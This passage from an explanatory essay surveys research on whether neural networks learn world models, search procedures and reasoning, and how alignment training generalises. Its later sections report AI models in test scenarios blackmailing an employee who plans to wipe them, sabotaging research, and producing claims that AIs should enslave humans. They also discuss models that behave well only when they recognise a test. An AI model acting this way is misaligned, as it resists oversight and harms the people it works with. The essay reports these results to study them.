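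A separate part of the network encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places. Being able to navigate is therefore partly separate from having a map.

The errors arose because the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their codes overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal for one intersection also acts as a signal for another at about two-thirds strength. The true signal fades when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. This situation was very rare in training, where trips started a median of nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the reconstruction test. Strengthening the true signal or removing the competing ones prevented many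 of the illegal turns.

The model also tends to give similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns, so confusing two of them often causes no immediate error.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes to the same place. The model encoded the correct shared intersection for every pair, including the 94 that failed the "same place" test. Those failures reflected problems later in the ride.

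This is strong evidence that the random-walk model has a map, because it includes interventions as well as probes. It doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes have one, and those models failed after far fewer detours. Random walks pass through each intersection in many different ways, which makes a network more likely to learn to treat it as one place. Changing the training objective can help too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) repeated the taxi experiment with models that had to predict several turns ahead, and these models more often treated two routes to the same place alike. Adding an objective that tied the network's internal states to those it would reach later in the real route made the models more robust to detours.

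### Ellipses or forces

The second experiment is about the orbits of planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the finished shape of these orbits as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later described the process that produces the ellipse, in which the sun pulls on the planet with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r². Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

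In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small new dataset) to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this.

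The model did badly. The team fitted formulas to its answers for five samples of solar systems and got a different law for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends only on the planet's mass. A simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample.

Two replies from 2026 dispute what this shows. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. In smaller tests, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of space.

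They therefore used ordinary coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. This improved the predictions, but what the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

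Two positions leave the network little choice. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for its next position, and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). To predict this well from two positions, the network has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

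Liu and colleagues also found that the networks with longer histories predicted better, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Choosing the most accurate model would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's process. However, the researchers gave every star the same mass. The masses varied in the original data, and a network can't infer from two positions how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls, so such a short history wouldn't be enough there.

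The other reply is that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but fitted a linear probe to the network without changing its weights. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05, and the network's encoding of speed and distance had weakened. They attribute this to fine-tuning on data with only one star, whose mass never varied.

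That doesn't explain the five strange laws, because Vafa and colleagues obtained them by fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for only about 83 per cent of the variation in force. Liu's networks with long histories encoded force about that well but encoded the ellipse much better, so the probe result doesn't show whether the original model was closer to Newton's laws or to Kepler's. Either way, the model's information about force was too rough, or too hard to reuse, for fine-tuning to build on.

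Internò and colleagues do have a good general point about fine-tuning, because they also found the opposite error. One network had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops, and a probe on its frozen weights estimated energy with an error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had already learned the process.

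It's still unclear whether larger physics models learn the right mechanism. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and found that success depended heavily on the system, the time span and how far conditions differed from those in training. More complex data and larger models sometimes helped but didn't reliably remove these differences.

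### A tree that shrinks to a finite machine

A recurrent network can learn a process that keeps working far beyond its training data. It updates a fixed-size set of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol it reads. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained such networks to compute the parity of rows of at most ten bits. Some of the networks then gave correct answers for rows of up to 10,000 bits.

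A finite automaton can do this task with two states, "even" and "odd", by switching between them at every 1. To see whether the network had learned a similar automaton, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct hidden state as an automaton state and recorded which state each further bit led to. They repeated this throughout training.

In the first phase, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence. A full tree for sequences of up to ten bits has 2,047 states (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024). It fits the training data but doesn't define an output for an eleventh bit. The second phase began as the training error reached zero. States merged until every further bit led back to an existing state, and the network then began to work on all the tested lengths at the same time.

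The sequences 11 and 00 show why hidden states merge. Both contain an even number of 1s, so the correct answer after any continuation is the same for both. Suppose the network is right about 00 followed by 1, but wrong about 11 followed by 1. If the hidden state for 11 moves towards the one for 00, the output for 11 followed by 1 also moves towards the right answer, because small changes in the hidden state cause only small changes in the output. Every continuation that the two sequences share strengthens this tendency to merge.

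In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model of two nearby states that always need the same outputs, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

d₀² − N × r × s, or zero if that is negative.

Here d₀ is the initial distance between the two states, N is the number of continuations in the data, r is the speed at which training changes the hidden states relative to the outputs, and s measures how strongly the outputs initially respond to a difference between the two states. More data therefore favour merging, as do small starting weights, which put the states close together. In the experiments, networks with too little data or large starting weights learned the training set perfectly but did no better than chance on long sequences.

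If training shifts two states at different speeds, they can move apart before they merge, which may explain why the tree appears first. The theory doesn't require a penalty on large weights, unlike the usual explanation of why networks trained on modular addition first memorise sums and then learn a general method.

About 103,000 pairs of states merged in the experiment, and the states in every pair agreed on all continuations. Many other pairs that could have merged didn't, so the final automaton had far more than two states, though it was still equivalent to the two-state one. Networks trained on randomly generated automata behaved similarly. The evidence is weaker for transformers, which have no single hidden state to update. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns merged but the hidden activity showed no clear merging.

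### Beliefs about a hidden process

An observer often can't know the state of a process and can only assign probabilities to the possible states. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, one flip that lands heads raises the probability that it is two-headed to 2/3, and a second raises it to 4/5. The observer's current probabilities are its belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

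In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols generated by processes with a few hidden states, and calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and for one process the points form a fractal. A linear probe recovered this fractal from the network's internal activity, although the training data contained neither the hidden states nor the beliefs.

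In another of their processes, each cycle has two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1, and 0 otherwise. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start of a cycle and after the first bit. But the next two bits will be equal if the first bit was 0, will differ if it was 1, and can be any pair at the start of a cycle. The transformer's activity distinguished these three situations even though they call for the same prediction of the next bit, so training it to predict one symbol at a time had taught it more than the next symbol's probabilities.

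The information in that case was spread over several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason why transformers don't simply copy an ideal observer's calculation. The observer updates its belief after each symbol, but an attention layer processes all the earlier symbols in parallel. In their small networks, the first layer carried out a restricted version of the update, and later layers refined it.

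These processes had only a few hidden states, and probes alone don't show that a network uses what it encodes. The evidence from the board game Othello is more mixed. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted legal moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

Teoh and colleagues point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier symbol, so it has little need to summarise the past. They add a second objective to next-symbol prediction, which is that a small helper network must be able to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. If the transformer meets both objectives perfectly, its internal state must be a belief state, because it is enough to generate the whole future one step at a time. This gives the transformer some of the pressure towards a compact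 state that a recurrent network has by design.

### Connecting the dots

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a large language model can combine facts scattered across its training documents to infer something that appears in none of them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, labelled only "City 50337". One distance only places the unnamed city on a circle, but three are usually enough to locate it. After training, the model could often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

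Other models trained on single coin tosses could describe how the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function. The results were unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated structures.

The models may have inferred a hidden cause from its scattered effects, which is what recovering a source process requires. Or they may have already had the right concept and only attached a new label to it. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about Paris. Making "City 50337" behave like "Paris" reduces the error on all the distance documents at once, so gradient descent can easily learn that link.

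Later work supports the second reading for some of these tasks. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the fine-tuning often amounted to adding one constant set of numbers to the network's activity, pushing it towards an existing concept. Choosing the right concept from indirect evidence still requires inference, but it is much easier than forming a concept that nobody has written about. A made-up city in the middle of the Atlantic would be a harder test, because no existing place would fit the distances.

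### Where pattern matching stops

Critics often say that language models only match patterns, without saying what that would rule out. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable definition. Two fragments of input are functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other has never changed the answer. Pattern matching means answering a new question by making such swaps until it turns into one from the training data. The data's coverage is the set of questions a learner can answer this way.

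"The capital of France" and "the host of the 1924 Summer Olympics" both refer to Paris. If a learner's training data gives "Seine" as the answer to a river question for both phrases, the learner might treat them as equivalent. It could then use facts about the capital's mayor to answer a question about the host city's mayor. But Rouen is also on the Seine, so one shared answer could be a coincidence. Chang and colleagues therefore count how many shared contexts, k, support swapping one phrase for the other.

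They tested this with small transformers on an artificial task with 50 symbols. The first two symbols of an input determine a hidden value, which together with the third symbol determines the answer. They chose both rules at random, so the networks had no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. With 5,000 training examples, every test question that combined familiar steps was within coverage at k = 1, but in practice one shared context wasn't enough. Even with 10,000 examples, the networks learned high-k questions much sooner than low-k ones, some of which were still improving slowly late in training. Outside the coverage, accuracy was still at chance, 1 in 50, after 50,000 passes through the data.

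The missing entries in the last result were random, so no learner could have worked them out, and the result isn't a defect of transformers. Other tasks have regularities that a learner can use outside the coverage. In modular addition, for instance, no two numbers are interchangeable, so the coverage contains only the training examples. The networks that learned to add on a circle must therefore have done more than match patterns in this sense.

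Pattern matching can also produce something like a mechanism. When the networks succeeded, they gave similar internal codes to pairs of symbols with the same hidden value, and the codes were more similar where k was higher. When one symbol affected the answer both directly and through the hidden value, the networks instead used different codes for the same hidden value in different contexts, much like the fractured representations in the network trained to draw a skull. The amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols, and it grew at the same rate in networks up to about 20 times larger.

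### Whether a partial model counts as understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. On this account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stable rules connect this model to the target, and the system predicts reliably as a result. A regularity is real if it has a description that is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance, which rules out a memorised table.

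Liu's network with a long history does have some understanding by this standard, since it replaces a hundred positions with a few numbers that describe an ellipse. It understands the shape of orbits well and the forces behind them less well. Freeborn calls this kind of partial understanding "fractured" and thinks deep networks often have it. They tend to rely on many locally reliable pieces with few general principles connecting them, and their internal variables don't match the ones a scientist would choose. The recurrent networks that learned to count 1s are an exception, because a single two-state rule works for inputs of every length.

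Someone who thinks understanding requires explaining causes would say the ellipse network doesn't understand orbits. Freeborn accepts that the criteria are too weak for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, so part of this disagreement is about what "understanding" means. The two sides should still agree on how the network would behave if the star suddenly lost half its mass. A network that computes the force could still predict the orbit after a change to one number, while one that continues the old ellipse would immediately make wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind in unfamiliar conditions, but they haven't tested it.

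## Whether training on steps or reasons works better than training on results

The networks that predicted planets' orbits received only positions, so they had to infer the forces. Another way to teach a process is to put more of it into the training data. For a problem with a definite answer, the data could include a trace, a written record of the steps that led to the answer. For conduct, the data could include the reasons for an action as well as the action.

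### Search records with the mistakes left in

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from clean solutions or from the messy searches that come before them. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given numbers, using each once.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of a search for a way to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search first multiplies 2 by 5, which makes 10 but leaves the 3 unused. Adding and subtracting the 3 gives 13 and 7. The search returns to the start, multiplies 2 by 3, then adds and subtracts the 5 to get 11 and 1. It returns again, adds 2 and 3, and adds the 5 to make 10. A clean solution would contain only the last two additions.

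Gandhi and colleagues used problems with four numbers, which allow up to 24 first moves (six pairs times four operations), 12 second moves and four third moves, or 1,152 sequences of moves in all. They wrote 12 search programs and used them to produce 500,000 records, of which only about 57 per cent ended in a solution. They trained one transformer on these records, including the dead ends, and another on the best solution to each of the same 500,000 problems.

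The model trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.73 per cent for the model trained on solutions. The search model did slightly worse than the average search program, but it had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search. It didn't simply copy one of the programs. The team then trained it repeatedly on its own successful searches, and separately tried a method that rewarded correct, short searches. The improved models solved 36 per cent of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs had solved.

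Part of the search model's advantage may come from having more attempts. A search counts as successful if the right path appears anywhere in it, and it can run to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other model gives one short answer. If attempts were independent, three tries at 25.73 per cent each would solve 59 per cent of the problems. Real attempts aren't independent, because all of them tend to fail on the hardest problems, but the effect is still large and the comparison doesn't control for it.

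*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares one long search with backtracking to many separate attempts, using equal amounts of computation. The long search did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. Training on fixed search records can limit a model to a poor strategy, and none of the strategies the researchers tried on Countdown produced searches that were both short and reliable. However, models that had learned to backtrack later gained much more from reinforcement learning than models that had not.

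Researchers can also improve the records. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) replaces one move in a model's search with a correct intermediate step, deletes everything after that point and has the model continue from there.

### Traces from the wrong maze

These results don't show whether a model follows the steps it writes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes and A\*, a standard search program. For each cell, A\* adds the number of steps taken so far to the number still needed if no walls were in the way. A cell five steps from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The program always continues from the cell with the lowest score, and its trace lists every cell it considers. Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether each line of a trace follows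 them.

The team trained transformers with about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Some models learned to write only the finished path. Others learned to write the A\* trace first and then the path. For a third group, each maze came with the trace of an unrelated maze, followed by its own correct path. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a valid path.

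| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls | Caves, after training on random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Training on traces helped a great deal, even when the traces came from other mazes. Models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found the path after writing an invalid trace. This happened in about 2 per cent of successes on mazes without loops and 19 per cent on mazes with random walls. In a separate test on problems harder than those in training, it happened in almost half.

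Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct paths, made the mismatch worse in one case. The success rate of the model trained on correct traces and random walls rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its successes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Harder problems reliably led to longer traces on familiar mazes, but on an unfamiliar kind the correlation between difficulty and trace length was only 0.02.

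So these models can't have depended on carrying out A\* correctly. They may have used the extra forward passes to compute something else, or benefited from practice at predicting searches. When the team swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent, so they conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. However, a swapped trace is still a legal search of a similar maze, and a model can learn from it which cells are neighbours and how paths run. The result therefore doesn't mean that any text would work.

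*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result for questions in ordinary language. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps and correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps and correct answers.

The steps matter more in Countdown than in the mazes, because in Countdown the solution has to appear in the search. A search trace for different numbers would never contain it. In the mazes, the path comes after the trace, so the network can produce the path without using the trace.

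The steps that large models write out also omit part of their computation. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Steps that the next step needs

On some tasks, a model can hardly reach the answer without using its steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to follow a list of instructions and write the state after each one. In one version, the state is like the position of a hand on a dial with six marks, and an instruction might move the hand two places. In another, there are five positions, and each instruction rearranges all five.

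If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always give the final state after a long list of rearrangements unless it writes intermediate steps. If it writes the state after each rearrangement, one layer is enough, because each state depends only on the previous state and the next rearrangement.

The models trained on short lists, typically of five instructions. They then handled much longer lists on the dial, but soon failed on the rearrangements. Huang and colleagues proved that this difference follows from the structure of the tasks. Only one dial instruction takes the hand from mark 2 to mark 4, whereas 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements take position 2 to position 4. The number of instructions that produce the same move affects how firmly the network's attention stays on the right instruction as the list grows.

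The team overcame this failure by having the model write out the steps for lists of ten instructions and training it on its own answers, then doing the same with lists of 20 and 40. Each round extended the range it could handle. This proves, for one small family of tasks, that training on steps can teach a process that works well beyond the examples.

### The record of a learner improving

A longer trace could cover a learner's whole progress. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on the histories of reinforcement-learning programs, from their clumsy first attempts to skilled play, a method they called algorithm distillation. In one task, an agent in a dark room of nine by nine squares gets a reward for reaching an invisible goal, and returns to the centre after 20 moves.

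With its weights frozen, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next, even for goals that weren't in its training. It often needed fewer attempts than the program whose learning history it was trained on. A transformer trained only on expert play didn't improve like this, so the learning history contained something that was missing from expert play. To improve, the transformer also needed a context long enough to cover several attempts.

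Byrnes and others doubt that the transformer had learned to learn. Rooms differ only in which of 81 squares holds the goal, so a little over six bits of information are enough to specify the difference. A model could produce the same rising scores by searching the room and then returning to the square where it found the reward. That strategy is useful, but it leaves nothing more to learn once the goal is found, whereas learning Breakout or linear algebra involves skills that build on one another for a long time. A convincing test would need a task like those, and would have to run far longer than the histories in the training data.

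### Automata before text

If what matters is practice at working out rules, the training data needn't involve people. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on cellular automata before any text. Each automaton updated a 12-by-12 grid of cells in ten colours, using random weights that stayed fixed. Unlike the automaton that grew a lizard, these had no target picture. The team discarded runs that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because those were too predictable.

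Every training sequence came from a different automaton, so to predict the next grid well, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the sequence rather than rely on a memorised one.

The main measure was perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training on 164 million tokens of automata before ordinary text gave a perplexity up to 6 per cent lower than training on text alone. It also worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of good-quality text. The effect on reasoning was mixed. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, but the gain was larger on a varied set of reasoning tasks.

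Lee and colleagues thought the gains were too persistent to be an accident of the starting weights. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They first reproduced an improvement of 5.4 per cent, then reduced the spread of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. Models with and without automata both improved, but those without improved more, and the gap between them closed.

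With the best starting weights for each method, extra training on automata still helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with a billion. When automata and text had to share a fixed amount of compute, using some of it on automata was never better than using all of it on text. Training several times on the same 100 million tokens of text worked better.

The models also lost what they had learned from the automata once training moved on to text. Mixing the automata into the text throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve predictions of the text. Stern's models in the fixed-budget tests had at most 881 million weights and Lee's largest had three billion, so larger models could still show a gain. On present evidence, though, much of the original improvement came from correcting a poor starting point.

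### Guessing the thoughts behind a text

Another approach is to keep human text and reconstruct the thinking its writers left out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had a language model write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each passage of mathematical text, then trained a smaller model on both the passages and these inferred thoughts. The smaller model solved 25.4 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on the same amount of raw text.

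A stronger model wrote those thoughts, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge passing to the smaller one. But Ruan and colleagues also had a model with a billion weights infer thoughts for itself, favouring those that made the text easier to predict. The model improved over at least three rounds of this. This result partly answers Newman's complaint that finished text omits the process.

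The method doesn't check whether an author had the thoughts that the model supplies. A textbook's author may have found a proof after trying five dead ends, while the model supplies a direct route that nobody took. As with the swapped maze traces, a reconstruction can be useful even if it is false, so the method may give a model a good way to reach results like the author's without recovering how the author worked.

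### From data to structure to conduct

Companies also use examples to train a model's conduct. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, mostly works by changing the data the model learns from. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this controls behaviour only indirectly. The data shape the structures that form inside a network, and these structures determine what the network does in situations the data don't cover. Good test results therefore don't guarantee good conduct in other situations.

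They also argue that a perfect set of examples might not help. In singular learning theory, a simple solution with a slightly larger error can be preferred to an exact but complex one until there is enough data. Suppose the values we want have a learning coefficient 50 higher than that of some shortcut, and the shortcut fails so rarely that its average error is only 0.001 higher. The shortcut is preferred as long as n/log n is less than 50/0.001, or 50,000, where n is the number of examples. That holds up to about 670,000 examples. "Be honest unless nobody could find out" might be such a shortcut if somebody could find out in almost all the examples.

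The mathematics describes Bayesian learners, and nobody can yet measure these quantities for human values in a large model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to small transformers in which gradient descent did approach the simpler solution first and the complex one later. They answer the objection that trial and error has been enough so far by noting that engineers built steam engines without a theory of heat, but had fatal accidents at higher pressures and then needed the theory. One could fairly respond that engineers learned a great deal from those accidents, and that we can run experiments on current models to find out which data work.

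### Refusals, reasons and advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments at Anthropic. Each test scenario gives a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model learns from emails that an employee who plans to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases on average.

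The team then trained copies of this model on different data:

| Additional training data | Tokens | Unethical choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with refusals and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

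The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The model in the examples behaves well in both, but in one set it mostly continues with its work, and in the other it discusses why the unethical option would be wrong. The team obtained these reasons by telling the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about its role, then deleted that instruction before training.

The advice data differ much more from the test. In them, a person asks for help with a situation in which breaking a rule would serve a reasonable goal, and the model gives a considered answer. The model itself has no goal to protect and no tools to misuse. Even so, training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about scenarios like those in the test.

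Most of the effect depended on the last step in writing the advice, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent. So training on conversations about ethics wasn't enough, and the quality of the reasoning in them mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like those in the test did little to improve behaviour outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like those in the test.

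A likely reason is that a narrow rule, such as "refuse when a scene looks like this one", fits every example of a refusal in the narrow training data but is useless when the scene changes. Kutasov and colleagues say that where safety training doesn't reach, a model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so its training may have applied more to the character called Claude than to AIs in general.

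They therefore tried to change those expectations directly by training a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, whereas the models that Stern and colleagues trained on automata soon lost what they had learned. The stories could describe a character's motives as well as its actions, though the team isn't sure that this is why they worked.

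This is good evidence that reasons help, but the data with reasons were also better written in other ways, so the two effects are hard to separate. The experiments used small and mid-sized models from one company and a limited set of tests.

### How far good conduct carries over

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at the same company as Kutasov and colleagues. They found real improvements, but these evidently haven't solved the problem.

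Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Lindsey's concern extends to behaviour that developers haven't anticipated, for which there may be no such score.

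### What narrow examples imply about their author

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

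In a control experiment, the code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. The wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. The model learned to write bad code in both cases, so that alone can't explain the misbehaviour. The two cases differed in the kind of person, or AI, who would plausibly write the code.

A later experiment by the same group shows this more clearly because it has little to do with morals. The group fine-tuned a model to use the bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century, and named the telegraph as an important recent invention. The simplest explanation for the old names is that the writer is from that time, and such a writer would have old-fashioned views on other subjects too.

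Researchers at OpenAI found something like this inside a model. Narrow training on bad examples strengthened a pattern of activity that had previously responded to quotations from villains and other immoral characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the misbehaviour more common, and weakening it made the misbehaviour less common. A few hundred good examples were enough to reverse the change, which suggests that the narrow training had switched the model to a character it had already learned.

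This could explain why a model learns so little from refusals. Suppose a malicious author leaves security holes in half of their programs and an honest author in one in a hundred. Seeing two programs with holes then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 2,500. But a decent author and one who has only recognised an obvious test would both refuse to blackmail anybody, so even ten thousand refusals leave the odds between those two unchanged. The author who only recognised the test would be less likely to write a careful explanation, or good advice about a different problem. This account of Anthropic's results is only a conjecture, and a capable impostor could give good reasons too.

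Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the same examples can support different values. Before alignment training, they had models read synthetic documents about the principles meant to guide them. Two models that then went through identical training on how to behave adopted different values, depending on which principles they had read about.
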